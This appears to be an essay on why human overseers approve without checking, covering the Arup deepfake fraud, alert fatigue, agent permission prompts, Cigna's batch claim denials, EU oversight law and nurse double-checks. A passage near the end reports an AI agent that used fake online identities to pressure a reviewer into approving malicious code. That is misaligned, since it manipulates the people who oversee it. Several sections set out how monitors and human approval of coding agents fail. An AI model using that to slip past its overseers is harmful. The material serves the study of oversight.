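Fraudsters can now fake the boss's face and voice as well. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered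 the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

The employee had noticed the warning sign and had looked for reassurance, so this wasn't simple obedience. The video call was a poor check because the fraudsters controlled everything the employee saw. Public accounts don't show how much the finance chief's rank mattered, and the familiar colleagues may have been just as persuasive. Still, the fraud had much in common with Dr Smith's telephone call. A finance chief may have reasons for secrecy that a junior employee doesn't know, and may resent being asked for proof. Calling the real finance chief on a known number would have exposed the fraud, whether or not fear or deference held the employee back.

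## The workload view: too many alerts, too little time and approval as a formality

The accounts clerk who is reluctant to phone the boss may also have sixty other payments to release before five o'clock. The workload view attributes most skipped checks to conditions like these rather than to the overseer's inattention or politeness. The employer decides how many items an overseer must approve, how long each may take, what information comes with it, and what happens to someone who falls behind. If those decisions leave no room for checking, even a more alert or braver overseer will skip checks.

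Part of the argument is simple arithmetic. An overseer who has H hours for checking, and receives n items that each take t hours to examine, can examine at most this share of them:

H / (n × t)

Suppose a developer supervises five coding agents, each of which makes 200 requests a day. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take eight hours and twenty minutes. If the developer can spare only one hour, they can read 12% of the requests and must either approve the rest unread or leave the agents idle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of many agents can fail.

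Defenders of the economic view use the same quantities to argue that the overseer chose sensibly, while those who hold the workload view reply that the employer had already made the choice. The 1993 flight-simulation experiment gives the workload view some support, because participants missed malfunctions while also steering and managing fuel but caught them easily when monitoring was their only task.

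### Why most warnings are false alarms

Alert fatigue starts because real danger is rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent asks for approval of every action, a person who always clicks "approve" will be right 99.9% of the time.

A filter that prompts only for suspicious actions helps a great deal, but most of its prompts are still false alarms. Suppose that it catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In 1,000 actions it will flag, on average, 0.89 dangerous ones and about 10 safe ones. The number of prompts for each danger it catches is

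1 + ((1 − p) × f) / (p × s)

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, f the share of safe actions that the filter flags, and s the share of dangerous actions that it catches. Here the answer is about 12. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the same filter would produce about 113 prompts for each danger.

Designers can reduce false alarms, but this usually means missing more dangerous actions. Anthropic has published error rates for a two-stage filter of its own. The quick first stage caught 93.4% of dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of safe ones. After a slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions, the filter caught 83% of dangerous actions and flagged only 0.4% of safe ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and every flag went to a person, the first stage alone would produce about 92 prompts for each danger caught, and the two stages together about 6. The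 detection rates are rough because they come from 52 real cases.

The more sensitive filter can protect people less. It flags 93.4% of dangerous actions rather than 83%, but it shows people 92 prompts for each danger rather than 6. If people recognised 80% of the flagged dangers when they saw 6 prompts for each, but only 40% when worn down by 92, they would stop 66% of all dangerous actions with the less sensitive filter (0.83 × 0.80) and 37% with the more sensitive one (0.934 × 0.40).

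Hospitals had this problem long before software teams did. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can usually override the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites older research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* still reports override rates of up to 90%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and so miss important ones.

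A high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. One large academic hospital found that its new system produced 48 alerts per admission, and that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode only the insignificant alerts would have had a 92% override rate without dismissing any that mattered. The hospital replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts. If the change removed only insignificant alerts, about a third of the remaining ones would matter, compared with one in twelve before.

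Doctors may also have a reason to override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 37% of the alerts between 2020 and 2024. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%, so there is no sign that they tired of the alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already taken such a drug, and about 4% of the others. Presumably they thought that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again, but the override rates can't show whether they were right.

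Some hospitals grade their alerts so that the important ones stand out. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. A mandatory alert presumably leaves a doctor little choice, so the 96.9% is weak evidence that doctors were paying attention. Reminders made up 42% of the roughly 124,000 alerts and stopped just 517 prescriptions. If a doctor takes three seconds to dismiss a reminder, each prescription stopped takes about five minutes of doctors' time. That may be a reasonable use of their time, but doctors also learn from dismissing some 50,000 reminders that they can ignore alerts.

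### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

A researcher can test whether people dismiss the wrong prompts by planting one that everybody should refuse. Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

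Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. Testers therefore blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they added little protection beyond what the classifier provided.

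Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue would produce this kind of decline, but the decline explains few of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, about 179 of them would have stopped the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Testers may have blocked so few commands even early on because they had become used to approving prompts in earlier work, or because they didn't understand the commands.

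The decline may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Someone who reads slowly gets through fewer prompts, so the testers who had already seen 50 when the dangerous one appeared may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the research company chose when to show each tester the dangerous prompt.

Two larger reasons for caution are that Anthropic sells the product and that the testers were not working on their own code. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment, so on the economic view they had little reason to read the commands. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, but probably not as careful as a developer with a year's work on the same computer. The trial is strong evidence that people approve dangerous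 commands when they have little at stake, but the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

Usage figures suggest that people refuse requests more readily when the requests are easier for a person to assess. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task. The difference doesn't measure vigilance, because a user may reject a safe plan in favour of a different design, while nearly every request to list files should be approved. Still, a plan usually arrives before the work starts, when changes are easy to make, and it describes the work in terms the user can dispute.

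Most permission prompts give the user much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt in commercial products is a single line of raw command text, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. Some products ask only whether to allow "this action", without any context. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person can approve or reject when asked without understanding anything about what the agent did.

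Refusing also tends to make more work than approving. Salerno and colleagues note that after a refusal, an agent usually looks for another way to do the job, which may well lead to another prompt. They conclude that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and doesn't necessarily mean people trust the agent more.

Many users eventually stop the prompts altogether. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let some shell commands through without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Many of the reports of mishandled files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* came from users who had switched the checks off.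 Those reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they don't show how risky it is to do this. They do show that when a designer asks for approval at every step, users may turn the prompts off entirely.

### Ten seconds a claim

Unlike a developer, an employee with a monthly quota often can't choose to slow down. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Its PxDx system compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000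 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the monthly scorecards it sent its doctors on the PxDx cases they had handled lead to a similar conclusion. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, that doctor would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

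An insurer might want such quick reviews because they save money. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests without reviewing the claims. PxDx made refusals cheap to process. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

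In the inequality from the first section, L was small for Cigna because patients paid for wrong refusals unless they appealed, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. One patient who appealed was himself a doctor. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D, saying only that the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

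Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see patient records. If so, the doctors signed without being able to check whether the patient needed the test. Cigna (2023) disputed the coverage that July, calling it "riddled with factual errors" and describing PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. Its lawyers say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, that the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. Such a review could catch a claim that the software had matched wrongly, but it would miss a medical reason that appeared only in the patient's file. The lawyers say that patients could supply such information on appeal.

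State insurance commissioners and members of Congress raised concerns after the report, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Patients sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for benefits but let some of them argue that Cigna had failed in its duty to act in their interests and had broken California's unfair competition law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides then proposed to spend until March 2027 on written arguments about whether the patients could sue as a group. The court has yet to decide whether the doctors'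 signatures amounted to a review.

### Who benefits from the signature

A signature can be useful to an organisation even if no one has checked anything. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes this argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. When critics object that an algorithm may be wrong or unfair, officials answer that a person will oversee every decision. Green cites research showing that people do this job poorly, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. The promise of oversight therefore does little to reduce the harm, but it lets the agency answer its critics and adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended.

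Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Workers at the Allegheny County hotline often departed from scores that were wrong, which counts against the first half of this argument. Green's proposal allows for such cases, since the county could present this as evidence that its oversight works. A stronger objection is that an imperfect pairing of person and machine may still do better than what it replaces. Skitka's students made more mistakes when their aid was wrong, but scored higher overall with it than without it. An agency that had to prove its oversight effective before starting might keep using a worse system in the meantime.

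In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, the operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the panel showed that the control system had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel was misleading.

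The developer who approved the fatal deletion is in a similar position. The log shows the developer's name beside the command, but not who decided to make the prompt one line long or to have one person supervise five agents. Shifting the loss onto the developer raises L, which makes checking more worthwhile. But if the developer has time to read only 12% of the requests, they also become answerable for the 88% they can't read.

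Blame doesn't always fall on the employee, however. ProPublica named several of Cigna's doctors, but the California suit names two Cigna companies as defendants. When a record shows how little time the employer allowed, the signature may be as awkward for the employer as for the person who signed.

### What the law requires

European lawmakers have tried to keep approval from becoming a formality. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety parts in certain products. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation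 bias.

Awareness of automation bias probably won't help much. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though the experimenters had told them that the aid made mistakes and the gauges didn't. On the workload view, awareness also doesn't solve the problem, because someone with ten seconds per case has no time to act on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticises the Act for concentrating on the providers of AI systems and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 does require the organisation using a system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might read "support" to include enough time, but neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee.

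None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation postponing them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

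Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations planning their oversight look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as a refusal of credit.

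Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click by an employee took a decision outside the rule, a company could avoid the rule for a second or two of wages. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in guidance they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight has to be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to lend.

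Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions if they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The change may reduce sham approval, since a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pay someone to approve it without reviewing it.

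Neither the European guidance nor the British Act sets a minimum time for a review, but a regulator can divide the hours a reviewer worked by the number of decisions they signed to find the most time each could have received. Cigna's doctors worked under American law, so these tests did not apply to them. A European insurer whose reviewer signed 121,000 refusals in two months would have to explain how the reviewer could consider all the relevant data for each one in ten seconds.

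## Do people hesitate to check a machine as they hesitate to check a person?

A reviewer with ten seconds per claim has no time to worry about giving offence. If workload is why reviewers skip checks, they would review claims properly with five minutes for each. If social awkwardness is the reason, they would do so only if questioning the software were less awkward than questioning a colleague, and it might not be. People may treat the machine as someone they could insult or who outranks them. Or they may worry instead about the people around it, such as the colleague who used it, the manager who bought it, or a court that will ask why they ignored it.

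The social cost of checking a machine is then a sum,

s = m + h

where m comes from the machine itself and h from those people. A designer can lower m by changing how the software words its answers. New wording does nothing for a clerk whose manager chose the software and dislikes hearing it criticised.

### Politeness to computers

The best-known evidence about machines is *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), in which 30 Stanford students took a lesson from a text-only computer. The computer showed each student 20 facts about American life, gave a test, marked eight of the twelve answers correct, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on that same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. People usually give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about himself or herself than to a third party, and the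 students did the same with the computer. Their average rating was 5.6 on the machine that had taught the lesson and 4.5 on the other machine.

The students didn't have to believe the computer had feelings. Nass and his collaborator Reeves argued that the brain responds automatically to social cues, whatever produces them, because for most of human history only living creatures behaved socially. If so, a few decades of familiarity with computers should not change this response.

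Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original script, and found an average of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suspects that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected, and been polite to both. The averages slightly support this, since both are closer to the original study's polite 5.6 than to its franker 4.5, but the two groups of students were about thirty years and an ocean apart. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, looked for the same effect with robots and didn't find it either. The original study had only ten people per group, so its result is weak evidence against these later findings.

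People may still be polite to chatbots, which are newer and more sociable than desktop computers, but research reviewed in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) found that this politeness declines over a conversation faster than it does between people. The research also found that users take a more direct and authoritative tone with an AI. In an older comparison by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people did more to defer to or appease a "human" interviewer than a computer one.

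All of this concerns politeness. Someone who rates a computer favorably when that same computer asks for the rating may still look up the facts it taught.

### Taking orders from a robot

People might defer to a machine in a position of authority even if they feel no need to be polite to it. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, asked 60 people to practise finding military vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. The first four times a participant tried to move on, a coach urged more practice, using words adapted from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot, or a modified robot vacuum cleaner.

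Participants kept going for about 21.5 minutes after first asking to stop with the human coach, and for just under 10 minutes with either robot. A humanoid body made no difference. In a second experiment, with 91 US Air Force cadets, participants again complied with robots, but less than with a human.

Ten minutes of unwanted practice is still a good deal of obedience, but participants may not have been obeying the robot. Haring and colleagues had no group that got the same advice from a box on the screen, which might have worked just as well because the advice carried the experiment's authority. In the robot groups, more conscientious people complied for longer, but there was no detectable link between compliance and agreeableness. That would make sense if participants were trying to do the task properly rather than please the robot, although 40 people are too few to rule out a modest link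 with agreeableness.

Other results, reviewed in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), are mixed. In one experiment, people protested more when a robot ran a tedious task than when a human did. In another, people who worked with a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority. So a machine can have authority, but someone has to give it, and a person who defies the machine may be worried about whoever gave it that authority.

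### Advice without embarrassment

If machines don't judge people, questioning them should be less awkward. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt and chose whether to explain it to a human adviser or an AI. Most chose the human when the cause was something like medical bills, but most chose the AI when it was frivolous spending, even though people considered human advisers more competent. In a second experiment, with 744 people, either enough embarrassment or a skilled enough AI could shift the choice to the AI.

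In the third study, people described an embarrassing problem of their own and were paid more for disclosing more. They justified their behavior to a human 33% of the time and to an AI 15% of the time. This is the best evidence that m is small, at least for the part of the social cost that comes from looking foolish, as when a trainee has to ask a consultant to explain a dose twice.

However, asking an adviser for help is different from doubting the adviser, and nobody asked these clients to find fault. The ease of asking could even do harm if the trainee takes the question to the system that recommended the dose instead of to a pharmacist. So also warns that the advantage disappears if people think another human will eventually read what they typed. Many employers keep such records, and where they do, the embarrassment returns as part of h.

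People react less emotionally to a machine, which can also remove a reason to object to it. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people do repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet workers stayed just as motivated and thought their treatment just as fair. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a muted emotional response to the AI's evaluations. Workers who got the same ratings from a person might have been angry enough to ask how that person chose them. An overseer who feels no awkwardness about checking a machine may also feel no indignation, and so skip the check because they have no motive to do it.

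### Colleagues and managers behind the machine

Overseers often check work that a person produced with a machine's help. Suppose a colleague submits a report written largely by a chatbot. A reviewer could question it by blaming the software ("it does make things up"), which sounds kinder than blaming the colleague. Whether this works depends on who people think is responsible for the report.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed or defied advice from a human or an AI. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser (37.8 on the researchers' measure) than onto an AI (35.7). The gap is less than a tenth of the usual spread between participants, and it didn't affect how much they punished the decision-maker. So people seem to hold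 someone who follows an AI at least as responsible as someone who follows a person. The experiment didn't measure offence, but a colleague is likely to take doubts about their report as doubts about them.

Managers also make it socially harder to check a machine. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The six doctors still made the final decision, and one radiologist said, "The human is still the gold standard." The five bankers had to explain to customers the loan decisions that the system had made. The other five, including restaurant crew and a recruiting director, used systems whose schedules or recommendations had become the expected course of action.

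Lee and colleagues found that formal oversight, workplace norms or the expectations of fellow workers could turn an AI's recommendation into a default. Workers then have to explain their decision only if they depart from it. Lee and colleagues call it accountability-authority asymmetry when workers answer for outcomes that the AI has largely decided. Their study used sixteen interviews, which can show how such pressure arises but not how common it is or how many checks it prevents.

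### What jurors make of an override

A professional who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have to defend the decision in court. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of Americans to judge a doctor whose patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

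Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including hospital physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Both papers conclude that rejecting advice to give standard care looks less reasonable than accepting it, while for nonstandard advice the two choices look much alike. But a doctor who rejects the AI's advice also gives a different dose, so this comparison mixes the effect of rejecting the advice with the effect of the dose. Grouping the same ratings by the dose the patient received separates the two effects.

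| Who judged | Dose given | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose | Penalty for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Americans, 2020 | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Americans, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| Americans, 2023 | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
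| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.22 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient got. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered the rating by only 0.68. Compared with a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice, one who rejected it lost 1.22 points for overriding the AI but gained 0.68 for giving the usual dose, which explains why the two choices looked similar. By 2023 the American penalty for overriding had fallen to about a third of its 2020 size, though the panels and the wording of the question also differed. The 0.07 and 0.24 in the German rows could be due to chance.

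Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

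If a lost case would cost the radiologist $200,000, the expected loss once a missed bleed reaches a jury is about $112,000 without an AI, $100,000 if the AI also missed it, and $150,000 if the AI flagged it. The higher expected loss gives the radiologist a reason to look harder at flagged scans. But the radiologist can avoid the risk altogether by reporting every flagged scan as abnormal without looking. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says patients then bear the burden of unnecessary tests and worry.

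Jurors seem to be more lenient when they can see that someone made a check. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study published in March 2026 in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's answer. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions.

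These experiments all used hypothetical cases in which the patient had already been harmed. Real jurors would hear experts from both sides, and most malpractice cases settle. None of the experiments included a human adviser, so they can't show whether jurors expect more deference to a machine than to a person. Ignoring a senior colleague who had spotted the bleed might look even worse. But this comparison hardly matters to a radiologist deciding whether to overrule the AI, because the fear of blame is there either way. Since that fear is about disagreeing with the AI, it mostly discourages people from acting on a fault they have found, rather than from looking for one.

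### Warm, fluent and quick to back down

If people skipped checks to spare a machine's feelings, they should check a friendlier machine less. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this with 199 people, who answered six hard factual questions using a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The chatbot was neutral with some participants, while with others it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further. A browser extension recorded which other sites participants opened.

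The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers. However, the estimate is imprecise, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect, and participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. Checking varied widely between people. For every question, 82 people opened a website other than an AI tool, while 63 never opened one, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open one. Opening a site didn't make people more accurate overall, so it was often a poor check.

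The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm. They marked their answers on a survey form rather than replying to the chatbot, so they had little reason to worry about offending it. More likely, the friendly tone made the wrong answers more convincing.

Asking people to look for faults removes most of the awkwardness of checking, but they may still not find them. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people to search a chatbot for problematic or unfair responses. In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected, and their trust rose whether or not they found any. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants took a professional tone, fast replies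 and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the probing raised trust or whether half an hour with any helpful chatbot would have.

Citations give people a way to check an answer, but people also seem to accept them in place of checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and trusted random citations less than accurate ones. Participants who hovered over the citations more often tended to trust the answers less. They may have found flaws, or they may have looked because they were already suspicious.

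Chatbots also tend to admit error readily, so users can challenge them without unpleasantness but learn little from the response. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and when a user asks "are you sure?" it backs down from 90% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. An answer it withdraws has only a 1.5% chance of having been wrong, compared with 1% for all its answers. Stating error rates in advance may be more useful. In the Brown experiment, when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clear was wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

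Machines can also apply social pressure on purpose. In 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent had used fake online identities to press a human reviewer to approve malicious code. The reviewer caught the code and refused to approve it.

### Separating the machine from the people

Only two of these studies, the one by Yazan and colleagues and the one on citations, recorded whether people looked at other evidence. Haring and colleagues measured obedience, and So's team measured disclosure. The rest collected ratings, verdicts on invented cases or interviews. From these studies, m looks small and h looks larger, but the evidence for h comes mostly from what jurors and workers say, and nobody has compared the two in a single experiment.

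Such an experiment could borrow the hidden readings from Manzey's life-support simulation, so that a computer records every look. Developers would review an agent's work, with the same planted errors and the same stated track record in every group. For some, the agent would reply to each check with a hurt remark. For others, it would stay silent. Separately, some would learn that the manager who receives a list of their checks had chosen the agent, and others that the manager had no stake in it. A manager has to see the list in every group, because being watched can make people more careful and would otherwise hide the effect of awkwardness. If C is the share of items that people check, then

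effect of m = C(silent agent, neutral manager) − C(hurt agent, neutral manager)

effect of h = C(silent agent, neutral manager) − C(silent agent, manager who chose it)

If the three shares were 70%, 68% and 52%, the machine would account for 2 points and the manager for 18. To measure the ordinary social cost, one more group would review identical work under a colleague's name, knowing that the colleague would be told of each check. The researchers would also need to record which errors people found but didn't report, since people who check may stay silent to avoid blame for overriding an AI.

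If each person made one decision, detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 people in each group. A laboratory version would probably underestimate h, because a fictional manager can't hold back anyone's promotion. A company could run the same comparison on its own staff, with real managers.

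## Do second checkers, forced deliberation and accountability restore real checking?

Tests of remedies can also help tell the explanations apart, because a remedy should work only if it addresses the actual cause. A second checker should catch much of what the first one misses if the misses come from brief lapses of attention. Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's should help if they approve without thinking. Holding them responsible for mistakes should help if they skip checks because someone else bears the loss. However, none of these remedies gives an overseer more time, and a second checker adds another colleague who might take offence.

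### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them to a patient. If one nurse finds a share r of the errors, and a second nurse independently finds the same share, the two together find

1 − (1 − r)²

of them, or 91% when each finds 70%. Independence here means that the second nurse is just as likely to find an error the first has missed as one the first has found. An independent check, which a person makes without seeing the first checker's answer, is supposed to bring this about.

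Hospitals adopted double-checking from engineering in the 1960s without testing whether it worked on a ward, according to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026). Johanna Westbrook, who studies patient safety at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a randomised trial of double-checking, published in March 2026. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs, with each nurse checking independently. The researchers planted harmless mistakes, known as seeded errors, which gave the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

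Pairs of nurses found 77.7% of the errors, and single nurses found 66.3%. Two fully independent checks at the single-nurse rate would have found about 89% (1 − 0.337²), so the pairs achieved only about half the gain expected from independent checking.

One possible reason is social loafing, making less effort on a task because someone or something else shares it. If loafing were the whole reason, each nurse's own detection rate would have had to fall from 66% to 53%. Nurses may also share blind spots. Suppose no nurse could recognise a fifth of the errors, perhaps because they involved a dose limit that few people know, and each nurse caught 83% of the rest. A single nurse would then find 66% of all the errors and a pair 78%, even if everybody tried as hard as ever. A third nurse like the other two would raise the total to about 90% if loafing were the cause, but only to 80% if shared blind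 spots were.

Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This presumably describes each nurse's own performance, since pairs together found more errors than nurses working alone. If each nurse's detection rate fell by 10%, to about 60%, two independent checks would find 84% of the errors. Loafing would then account for about 5 points of the 11-point shortfall.

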